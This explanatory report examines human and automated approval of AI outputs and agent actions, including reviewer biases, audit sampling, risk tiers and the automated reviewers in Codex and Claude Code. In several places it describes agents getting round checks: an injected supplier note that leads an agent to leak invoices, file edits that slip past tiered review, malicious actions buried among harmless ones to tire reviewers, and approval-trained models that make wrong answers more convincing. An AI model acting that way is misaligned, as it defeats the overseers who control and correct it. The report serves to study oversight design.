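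The approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code, so in practice they removed most of the approval requirement. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

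Hospital staff have responded similarly to excessive alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitoring, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. Some staff disabled alarms because earlier experience had exhausted them.

Some programmers may turn off prompts only in an isolated environment where the agent can't damage anything important, and Anthropic's figures don't separate these sessions from others. But where real data are at risk, turning off prompts lowers the catch rate. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and people blocked 13.6 percent of them whenever a prompt appeared, the sessions without prompts would bring the overall catch rate down to about 10 percent.

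## How seeing the AI's answer first hides its errors

A reviewer who is rested, well paid and looking for mistakes can still miss one because they saw the AI's answer before examining the evidence. Approval gates nearly always show the answer first, which leaves reviewers' decisions open to confirmation bias, automation bias and anchoring.

### Three biases with the same result

Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgement towards the first number or answer one sees. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, after experiments in which people's estimates moved towards even an irrelevant number.

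An AI system might report that 40 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells when the true figure is 20 percent. A pathologist with automation bias enters 40 without examining the sample properly. One who anchors starts from 40, adjusts downwards and stops too soon, at 30. One with confirmation bias studies the sample but pays most attention to areas crowded with tumour cells, and concludes that 40 is about right. All three estimates are too high, and the hospital's records would show only the numbers, not how each pathologist reached them.

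In principle, an experiment could tell these biases apart. Automation bias should weaken if people believe the number came from a colleague. Anchoring should persist even if they know the number was drawn at random. Confirmation bias should affect which parts of the sample they look at, which an eye tracker can record. But many studies only compare people's decisions with and without the AI's answer, and any of the three biases could produce any difference they find.

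One experiment with 28 pathology staff has served as evidence for three biases. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, analysed it for confirmation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same people's judgements for automation bias and anchoring, using a single measure of reliance on the AI for both.

### How the answer becomes a hypothesis

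Suppose an AI system reports that a company emitted 533 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020. A reviewer checking this figure will probably look for 533 in the company's table and, on finding it, feel that the answer is confirmed. But the number may be in the 2019 column, in which case the reviewer has found the source of the error and mistaken it for support. Someone who had to find the 2020 figure without seeing the AI's answer would have started with the 2020 column.

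Seeing the AI's answer first can also change how a reviewer reads ambiguous evidence. A footnote might mention that some of the company's sites are missing from the table. The missing sites could make the AI's figure unusable, or they could be a handful of empty offices. A reviewer who already believes the figure will find the harmless reading more natural and may stop checking.

People who approve AI outputs get their first impression from the AI, but doctors make a similar mistake with first impressions of their own. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study in which 13 percent of psychiatrists looked mainly for information that would support their initial diagnosis, which made them more likely to get the diagnosis wrong.

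The greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues offers modest support for this account. Checkers were less likely to catch a real number taken from the wrong part of the table than a mistyped or invented number, which didn't appear in the table. They also spent about as long on average checking wrong values (54 seconds) as correct ones (55 seconds). However, the first result could mean that numbers from the wrong part of the table are harder to spot whether or not people see the AI's answer first.

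### When trusting the answer is reasonable

Approving an output despite a warning sign isn't always bias. If the AI is usually right, a sensible reviewer should need strong evidence to reject its answer. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds of an error after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the output were wrong than if it were right. An output with a 5 percent chance of being wrong has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, of being wrong. If the reviewer then notices something eight times as likely to appear in a wrong output as in a right one, the odds rise to 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30 percent.

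A reviewer with confirmation bias might treat the same evidence as only twice as likely to appear in a wrong output as in a correct one. The odds of an error then rise to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10 percent. If the organisation wants outputs rejected whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20 percent, this reviewer approves an output they should have rejected. The table extends the example to several independent warning signs of the same strength.

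| Warning signs noticed | Chance of an error, evidence at full weight | Chance of an error, evidence discounted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 10% |
| Two | 77% | 17% |
| Three | 96% | 30% |

The biased reviewer needs three warning signs to become as suspicious as the unbiased reviewer is after one. Both start with a correct estimate of the AI's error rate, so this mistake differs from over-trust, in which the starting estimate is too low.

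If a system is wrong only once in 1,000 outputs, the same warning sign, even when given full weight, raises the chance of an error to just 0.8 percent, so approval is reasonable. When a reviewer notices the warning sign and approves anyway, an observer needs to know the error rate and the strength of the evidence to tell justified trust from bias.

### Pathologists with and without AI

Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample partly because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. They usually do it by eye because counting cells takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants judged 20 images alone and the same 20 two weeks later with a real AI model's predictions. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred before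 time ran out.

The 2024 paper looked at cases in which the pathologist had been wrong alone and was still wrong with the AI. It estimated how much weight the final answer gave to the AI's figure and to the pathologist's first estimate. When the AI's figure was close to the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.25 for the first estimate. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI's figure was close to their own (3.87 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale). Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation, because the AI's error makes the human error look sound.

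Agreement between two estimates is normally a good reason for confidence, and a reader who doesn't know how reliable an adviser is can reasonably trust one who agrees with them. But agreement is misleading when the reader and the adviser make the same mistake for the same reason. For example, tumour cells are often larger than the cells around them, so anyone who judges by area will overestimate their number.

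The comparison has technical weaknesses too. The 78 cases with similar estimates were included only if the final answer was wrong in the same direction as the AI's, a condition that didn't apply to the other 139. It is also hard to estimate separate weights for two numbers that are nearly the same.

Time pressure unexpectedly made participants rely more on the AI, but made it matter less whether its figure was close to their own. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may take over from confirmation bias when people are in a hurry, since they then rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

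One common DNA test needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading result. In the 2026 paper, pathologists moved their estimates across the threshold in line with the AI's advice in 67 of 560 judgements. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38.

The paper's automation bias rate of 7 percent comes from those 38 cases. But this is a share of all judgements, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among judgements in which the pathologist's first answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong. If there were, say, 100 of these, the rate would be 38 percent.

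The AI still reduced the typical error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. A tool can therefore make people more accurate overall while causing errors they would not have made alone.

### How much weight an answer deserves

To measure anchoring, researchers often use the "weight of advice":

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

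If a pathologist first estimates 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. Across all the images, Rosbach and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.44 for the AI's advice and 0.55 for the pathologists' first estimates. Under time pressure, the two weights were almost equal.

A weight near one half is not necessarily too high. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither leans consistently high or low, the most accurate average gives the AI a weight of

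s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's errors and a is that of the AI's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically twice as large, it is 0.2. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a weight of about half is often rational, and that people usually give advice only about 30 percent. Better evidence for a bias is that poor predictions also pulled the pathologists' estimates, though less strongly than good ones.

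Even this pull may not be entirely due to the AI. No control group judged the images twice without it, so it is unclear how much people's estimates would have changed anyway. Someone who badly overestimates the first time will usually come closer to the truth on a second look. If the AI's figure is also closer to the truth, the change looks like movement towards the AI, even if the person ignored it.

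### When saying no takes more work

Beck and colleagues (*Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) tested whether people accept wrong answers to save effort. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group flagged fewer figures and let more errors through.

But they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra step seems to have discouraged both correct and mistaken rejections. Many approval gates also make rejecting harder than approving, because approval takes one click while a useful rejection needs an explanation.

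The AI's answers were the same in both groups and only the effort needed to disagree changed, so the design of the form led people to accept more of the AI's errors. In a log of decisions, this result could be mistaken for automation bias.

The researchers also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions of the AI affected later checks. This had no meaningful effect. The £0.75 bonuses, which went only to the most accurate tenth of participants, made no difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the bonuses were out of reach.

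People's attitude to AI was the best predictor of their performance. A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures. The study didn't assign these attitudes, so sceptics may have some other trait that makes them good at checking, and changing a reviewer's opinion of AI might not improve their work.

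### When the AI gives its reasons

A written rationale gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. News reports in 2026 said that written rationales made 228 evaluators defer more to an AI system in an experiment by researchers at Harvard and elsewhere, but the original research supports a narrower claim.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social-purpose projects. Evaluators decided which of 48 entries to a global health challenge should go on to the next stage. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a rationale. According to the original paper, the 228 evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, though Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do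 more harm than good*, calls them all experienced.

According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations agreed with about 75 percent of them, with or without a rationale. Those who never saw the recommendations reached the same decision 54 percent of the time, so most of the added agreement came from seeing an answer at all. When the AI recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, however, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Rationales made no significant difference for objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application.

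The effect on quality is less clear, because the findings differ between versions of the research. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that evaluators in both AI groups did better than those who worked alone, and that rationales added no further benefit. In the newer version that Wright describes, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. When a rationale was included, evaluators wrongly rejected many more promising entries. Rejections counted as wrong if they disagreed with a panel of experts, since nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

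More encouragingly, mouse tracking showed that evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they had a rationale to read. They may have clicked more because they already had doubts, but the result is consistent with the idea that reasons help when people can verify them.

Other experiments also suggest that explanations help or harm depending on whether the AI's answer is right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnoses from 257 medical students and found that explanations made the students more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the two effects were the same size, explanations would raise overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than half the time, but they would lower the share of AI errors that people catch, which is a poor tradeoff when the purpose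 of approval is to stop errors.

A more dramatic result from 2026 weakened on re-examination. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, in which people caught 16.2 percent of the AI's mistakes when they read a fluent explanation and 37.5 percent when they saw only its confidence score. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In August they revised their paper, reported that the differences between types of support were not statistically significant (p = .055), and dropped the word "persuasion".

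By Bayes' rule, an AI's explanation is evidence for its answer only if it would be less convincing when the answer is wrong. If the AI can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the explanation should not change the reviewer's mind. A claim the reviewer can look up does provide evidence, because it will often fail the check when the answer is wrong.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

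Training in the use of AI does not prevent these mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which doctors could consult ChatGPT suggestions about fictitious patients. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70 percent chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the other group's included serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

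Doctors given the flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, according to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter. The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors would be about 23 percentage points instead of 11.6.

The trial compared doctors given wrong advice with doctors given right advice, so the gap in their scores combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Doctors without AI might have scored in between. A third group without suggestions would have shown how many of the errors doctors would have made anyway.

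*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT suggestions that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the judgement of three other AI models. These doctors scored significantly higher, so some diagnostic mistakes were avoidable. However, they may have trusted the other models' ratings instead of checking the medicine themselves.

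### Errors that get past the reviewer

Omissions are a particular risk because a reviewer tends to check what is on the screen. Suppose an AI system summarises a contract and lists five of its six obligations. The reviewer can compare each of the five with the contract, find them all correct and approve the summary. To notice the sixth, they would have to search the contract for obligations missing from the summary. Every screen in the study by Beck and colleagues showed a value to check, so its catch rates don't cover omissions.

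Plausible but mistaken reasoning is also hard to catch, because each step looks normal and the reviewer may not think to apply the rule it breaks. The checkers in that study missed most errors of this kind, even though a summary of the reporting rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Some faults can't be seen in the output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which examines whether AI models follow instructions about how to do a task, asked ten volunteers to judge from text alone whether a model had complied. The volunteers barely agreed with one another, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. The task was deliberately hard, and the volunteers' mistake in these cases was to doubt models that had complied. Even so, a reviewer can't reliably confirm that an agent ran its tests by reading the agent's own report.

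Reviewers can miss errors unlike those people make, because they have learned where people tend to make mistakes. Clear prose and tidy formatting are often signs that a colleague took care, but a language model can produce both around an invented reference. A reviewer who relies on these signs will look hardest at clumsy passages and skim the polished ones.

But strange errors may sometimes be easier to see. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more with an AI system that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors looked alien. They also describe a study in which doctors assessed the risk of repeated ear infections. Almost nobody changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI had given the same one, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. Reviewers may notice an alien error if they look directly at it, but miss it if it is somewhere they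 wouldn't think to look. They can miss a human-like error even when they inspect it closely, because they would have made it too.

### What training on approval selects for

Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings or comparisons of outputs, which makes the kind people prefer more common. An error that looks right to raters earns the same approval as a correct answer, so the errors that remain after training are arguably the ones people can't see.

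A hypothetical model makes 200 errors in every 1,000 outputs, half of them obvious and half convincing. Raters reject 90 percent of the obvious errors, 20 percent of the convincing ones and no correct outputs. The table shows what happens when the same raters review the model's outputs after training that makes them resemble the approved ones, and after training that teaches the model to make every error convincing.

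| | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share of errors that are convincing | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 50% | 55% | 90 |
| Model copies approved outputs | 101 | 89% | 28% | 73 |
| Model makes all its errors convincing | 200 | 100% | 20% | 160 |

In the second row, the error rate falls by half but escaped errors fall by only a fifth, because most of the remaining errors are hard to see. Reviewers are no less careful than before, but they catch a smaller share of the errors. This is still an improvement, since fewer errors escape. Approval training makes matters worse only if it creates new convincing errors, as in the third row, rather than just leaving the old ones in place.

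There is some direct evidence that training on human approval can make a model's errors harder to catch. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared language models before and after such training, using programming problems and questions about long texts. The trained models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people who had limited time to check, so people accepted more wrong answers. The time limits matter because raters who checked thoroughly would have rewarded fewer of the convincing errors.

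Most experiments on reviewers, including the greenhouse-gas study and the trials with doctors, can't test the argument because the researchers planted the errors themselves. These experiments show that people miss convincing errors, but not that training makes such errors more common.

The effect may be weaker partly because developers also train models on tasks with automatic checks, such as code that must pass tests or mathematics with a known answer. An answer that only looks right earns no reward on these tasks unless the check has a gap. But text can persuade people even if it doesn't come from training on approval. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) points out that the reasoning some models write before they answer is meant to improve performance, not to persuade. Yet, as its title indicates, people who saw this reasoning trusted the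 AI more and made less use of what only they knew.

### Rejecting sound work because a machine did it

People can also distrust a good answer because of its source. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it often follows a visible mistake. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even though it outperformed humans overall. At an approval gate, one memorable failure could lead a reviewer to reject sound work for weeks.

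Aversion to AI advice and confirmation bias can affect the same person. The pathologists seldom changed their judgment when the AI contradicted them, whether the AI was right or wrong, but gave its answer extra weight when it shared their mistake. Such a reviewer benefits least from the AI when it could correct them and is harmed most when it makes the same mistake they do. Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer would not necessarily help with this, because it gives them a first opinion to defend.

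Scepticism looked like an advantage in the greenhouse-gas study partly because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Where errors are rare, the extra outputs that a more sceptical reviewer rejects would mostly be correct.

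## Reviewing fewer outputs: risk tiers, sampling and automated reviewers

Sending more outputs to a human reviewer can let more harmful ones through. Each harmless output uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and a reviewer with none left will approve a harmful one. An organisation might therefore make review safer by sending fewer outputs to it, but choosing which ones to leave out is difficult.

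### A reviewer who wears out

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this argument into a simulation. A program gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score, and escalates the actions that score above a threshold. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20 percent:

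reliability at review ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is catching only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. A high threshold for review lets dangerous actions run unreviewed and a low one tires the reviewer, so a threshold in between lets the least danger through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
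|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the best rate falls in the middle because of that assumption. All the results come from the same 125 actions, which Turan chose for their difficulty and labelled alone. Two-thirds needed approval or blocking, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's seeded-error study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

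The result depends on the risk score as well as on fatigue. In Turan's formula, adding a review at the end of the queue never makes an earlier review worse, and even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions. Escalating a random 64 percent of actions would therefore usually be worse than escalating all of them. Reviewing fewer actions helps only if the ones the score keeps out of the queue are mostly harmless, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner.

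An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 escalations and the program escalates 88 percent of routine actions. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one has a 40 percent chance of approval. If the program escalates only 26 percent of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the malicious one has any chance of approval.

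### Tiers by reversibility and harm

Many organisations sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still review an action if it was irreversible, novel or high-impact, if it affected the outside world, or if the system had little confidence in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would also relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends doing this for one class of action at a time, since a good record of editing files is no evidence that an agent can be trusted with payments.

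Tiers give up any chance of stopping a harmful output that lands in the wrong tier. The overall catch rate is

share of bad outputs that reach the reviewer × the reviewer's catch rate on them

If 80 percent of bad outputs reach the reviewer and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those, the overall catch rate is 64 percent. Reviewing everything would catch more unless the larger load lowered the reviewer's catch rate to 64 percent or less.

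Drawing the line between risk tiers is hard. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's automatic mode, which lets agents edit files inside a project without a check. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8 percent were such edits. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Because the tiers depended on how the agent acted, a risky change could go through unchecked as a routine file edit.

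People also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, in a different role each time. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. The reviewers were simulated, but real managers would probably differ too.

Letting users set the tiers may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

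The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but this group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group.

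The experiment is evidence against the idea that people who see fewer prompts will automatically read them more carefully. It doesn't contradict Turan's model, because eighteen prompts would not tire the reviewer in that model. The three designs differed in several ways, however, and Yan can't tell which difference lowered the blocking rate.

### One approval for a whole task

Another option is for the reviewer to approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. The reviewer then makes one larger decision instead of dozens of small ones, and can notice problems in the whole task that aren't visible in any single step.

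*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

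Eighty people judged requests from workflows of up to 12 steps. Those shown a conventional prompt approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests. Those shown the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. With a summary of the steps' combined effect, people approved 24.2 percent, though the difference between the summary and the log could be due to chance. A typical decision took 33 seconds with the summary, twice as long as with the conventional prompt, but still less than the three minutes or more that twelve conventional prompts would take.

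Approving a plan at the start would not have prevented the leak, because the agent deviated from the plan after reading the supplier's note. Reviewers who approve only the plan have no control over what happens later, unless something checks that the agent follows the plan or a person reviews the result before it leaves the company.

When people review an agent's work only at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming the agent's work at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it.

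A rough calculation gives the best spacing. Suppose each step takes s minutes and has a probability p of an error that spoils the work until the next check, and each check takes c minutes. With a check every k steps, an error wastes about k/2 steps on average, so checking and rework together cost about c/k + psk/2 minutes per step. The cost is lowest when

k = √(2c / ps)

If steps and checks each take a minute and 2 percent of steps go wrong, the person should check about every ten steps. Checking and rework then take roughly 0.2 minutes per step, compared with more than a minute if the person checks every step. The formula applies only to mistakes that someone can fix by redoing the work. A step that deletes the only copy of a database needs its own check.

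### Caps on a reviewer's load

An organisation can limit how many outputs it produces instead of choosing which ones to review. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk tier. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. If each review takes five minutes and a reviewer should be busy for no more than 70 percent of an eight-hour day, the cap is 67 reviews a day.

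A cap protects the time available for each decision, and evidence from patent offices suggests that this time matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

A cap reduces output. Work still has to wait for a reviewer, but the wait comes before the agent starts it. The cap has to limit the amount of review work rather than the number of items, since a patent application with fifty claims takes far longer to examine than one with three. Pull requests also vary in size, and a cap on their number would encourage developers to submit larger ones.

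Naito argues that hiring can't replace a cap when submissions keep growing at a compound rate. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit. A company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them if it is willing to forgo the work.

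### Auditing a sample afterwards

Asynchronous reviewers can check only a random sample of outputs, which gives them time to be thorough. They can also use the sample to judge whether the error rate is low enough that outputs don't need approval before use.

Suppose a fraction q of outputs contain errors. The probability that n randomly chosen outputs are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. If this is below 5 percent and the audit still finds nothing, the organisation can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below q. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

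n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

| Claim about the error rate | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.85% | 351 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 0.85 percent row uses the threshold from Lijo's main example, below which checking an output costs more than it saves. At five minutes each, 351 audits take about 29 hours, whether the AI system produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. If the audit finds one error, the organisation needs about 4.7/q audits, or roughly 560, to make the same claim. If auditors notice only half of the errors, it needs twice as many clean audits, because an output that passes may still contain an error.

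A high average can also hide categories where a system does poorly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an AI system that extracted 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent of the time in its worst category. Showing that the error rate was below 0.85 percent in every category would take 28 separate samples, totaling 9,828 audits with no errors. The paper's method finds problems with fewer checks by learning which categories look weak and sampling more from them.

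Choosing outputs the AI system was unsure of is riskier. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that this under-represents the errors a model makes confidently. Suppose 900 outputs are high-confidence with a 1 percent error rate, and 100 are low-confidence with a 20 percent error rate. An auditor who checks 50 of each should expect errors in about 10.5 percent of the sample, although the true rate across all 1,000 outputs is 2.9 percent. Weighting each group by its size corrects the estimate, but the auditor should expect only 0.5 errors among the 50 high-confidence outputs, which is too few to measure that group's error rate well.

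A second AI model can check many more outputs than a person can, but people still have to measure the second model's mistakes. If it flags a share f of outputs, catches a share C of the errors and wrongly flags a share F of the good outputs, then

error rate = (f − F) / (C − F)

If a model flags 5 percent of outputs, catches 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones, the error rate is about 3.8 percent. If it wrongly flags 4 percent of the good ones instead, the error rate is only 1.3 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on F, the share of good outputs wrongly flagged, which an organisation can learn only from outputs that people have checked.

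Sampling is mainly a way to measure errors. Reviewers who audit 5 percent of outputs never see 95 percent of the errors, and they find the rest only after the errors have taken effect. Sampling also reveals little about very rare disasters. Showing that fewer than one action in 100,000 destroys data would require auditing about 300,000 actions and finding none that did, and an update to the model could make the result obsolete.

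### How automated reviewers work

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced most approval prompts in their coding agents with a separate AI reviewer. The agent still has to wait for a decision before acting, but the wait is short and the reviewer doesn't get tired.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Only actions that would go beyond these limits need approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits and needed no approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three. Sessions stopped for human approval about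 200 times less often than in manual mode.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is shown the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. After a denial, the agent gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

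The reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests, which is as ambiguous as a high approval rate from a person. Tests with known bad actions are more informative. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues caution that people have misled the reviewer into approving commands. It also can't be relied on to stop a model that hides its intentions, because the model might make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

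Claude Code's automatic mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on August 14, 2026. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision on each action that needs review, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons through it before deciding. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the filter alone flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6 percent to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

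Anthropic's reviewer is given less information than OpenAI's. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes tool results because they might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a file or job or made it up. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

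### How they compare with people

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, whose own catch rate was 13.6 percent, Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands to its automated reviewer.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The automated reviewer blocked 937 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding this kind of human approval would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 percent.

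Their mistakes also overlapped, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. The testers blocked 14.6 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only six (5.2 percent) of the 116 it wrongly allowed. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116.

The 89 percent applies to commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. On the ambiguous tasks in Ji and colleagues' tests, an earlier version missed 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's instructions. Among only the actions that reached the reviewer, it missed 70.3 percent of those that exceeded instructions and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the type of task, and Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since. Still, the gap is too large for a single catch rate to describe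 how well the reviewer works.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in automatic mode against hidden instructions. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. If the attempts were independent, the 3/q rule puts the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4 percent. If repeating an attack always gives the same result, there are only 72 trials and the limit is about 4 percent. Nearly all the attacks also failed without the reviewer, with an average success rate of 0.09 percent, so the test is weak evidence of how much the reviewer adds. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted the case against constant prompts but asked for outside confirmation of the security results.

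Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm the user had not explicitly requested. It found serious harm, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode.

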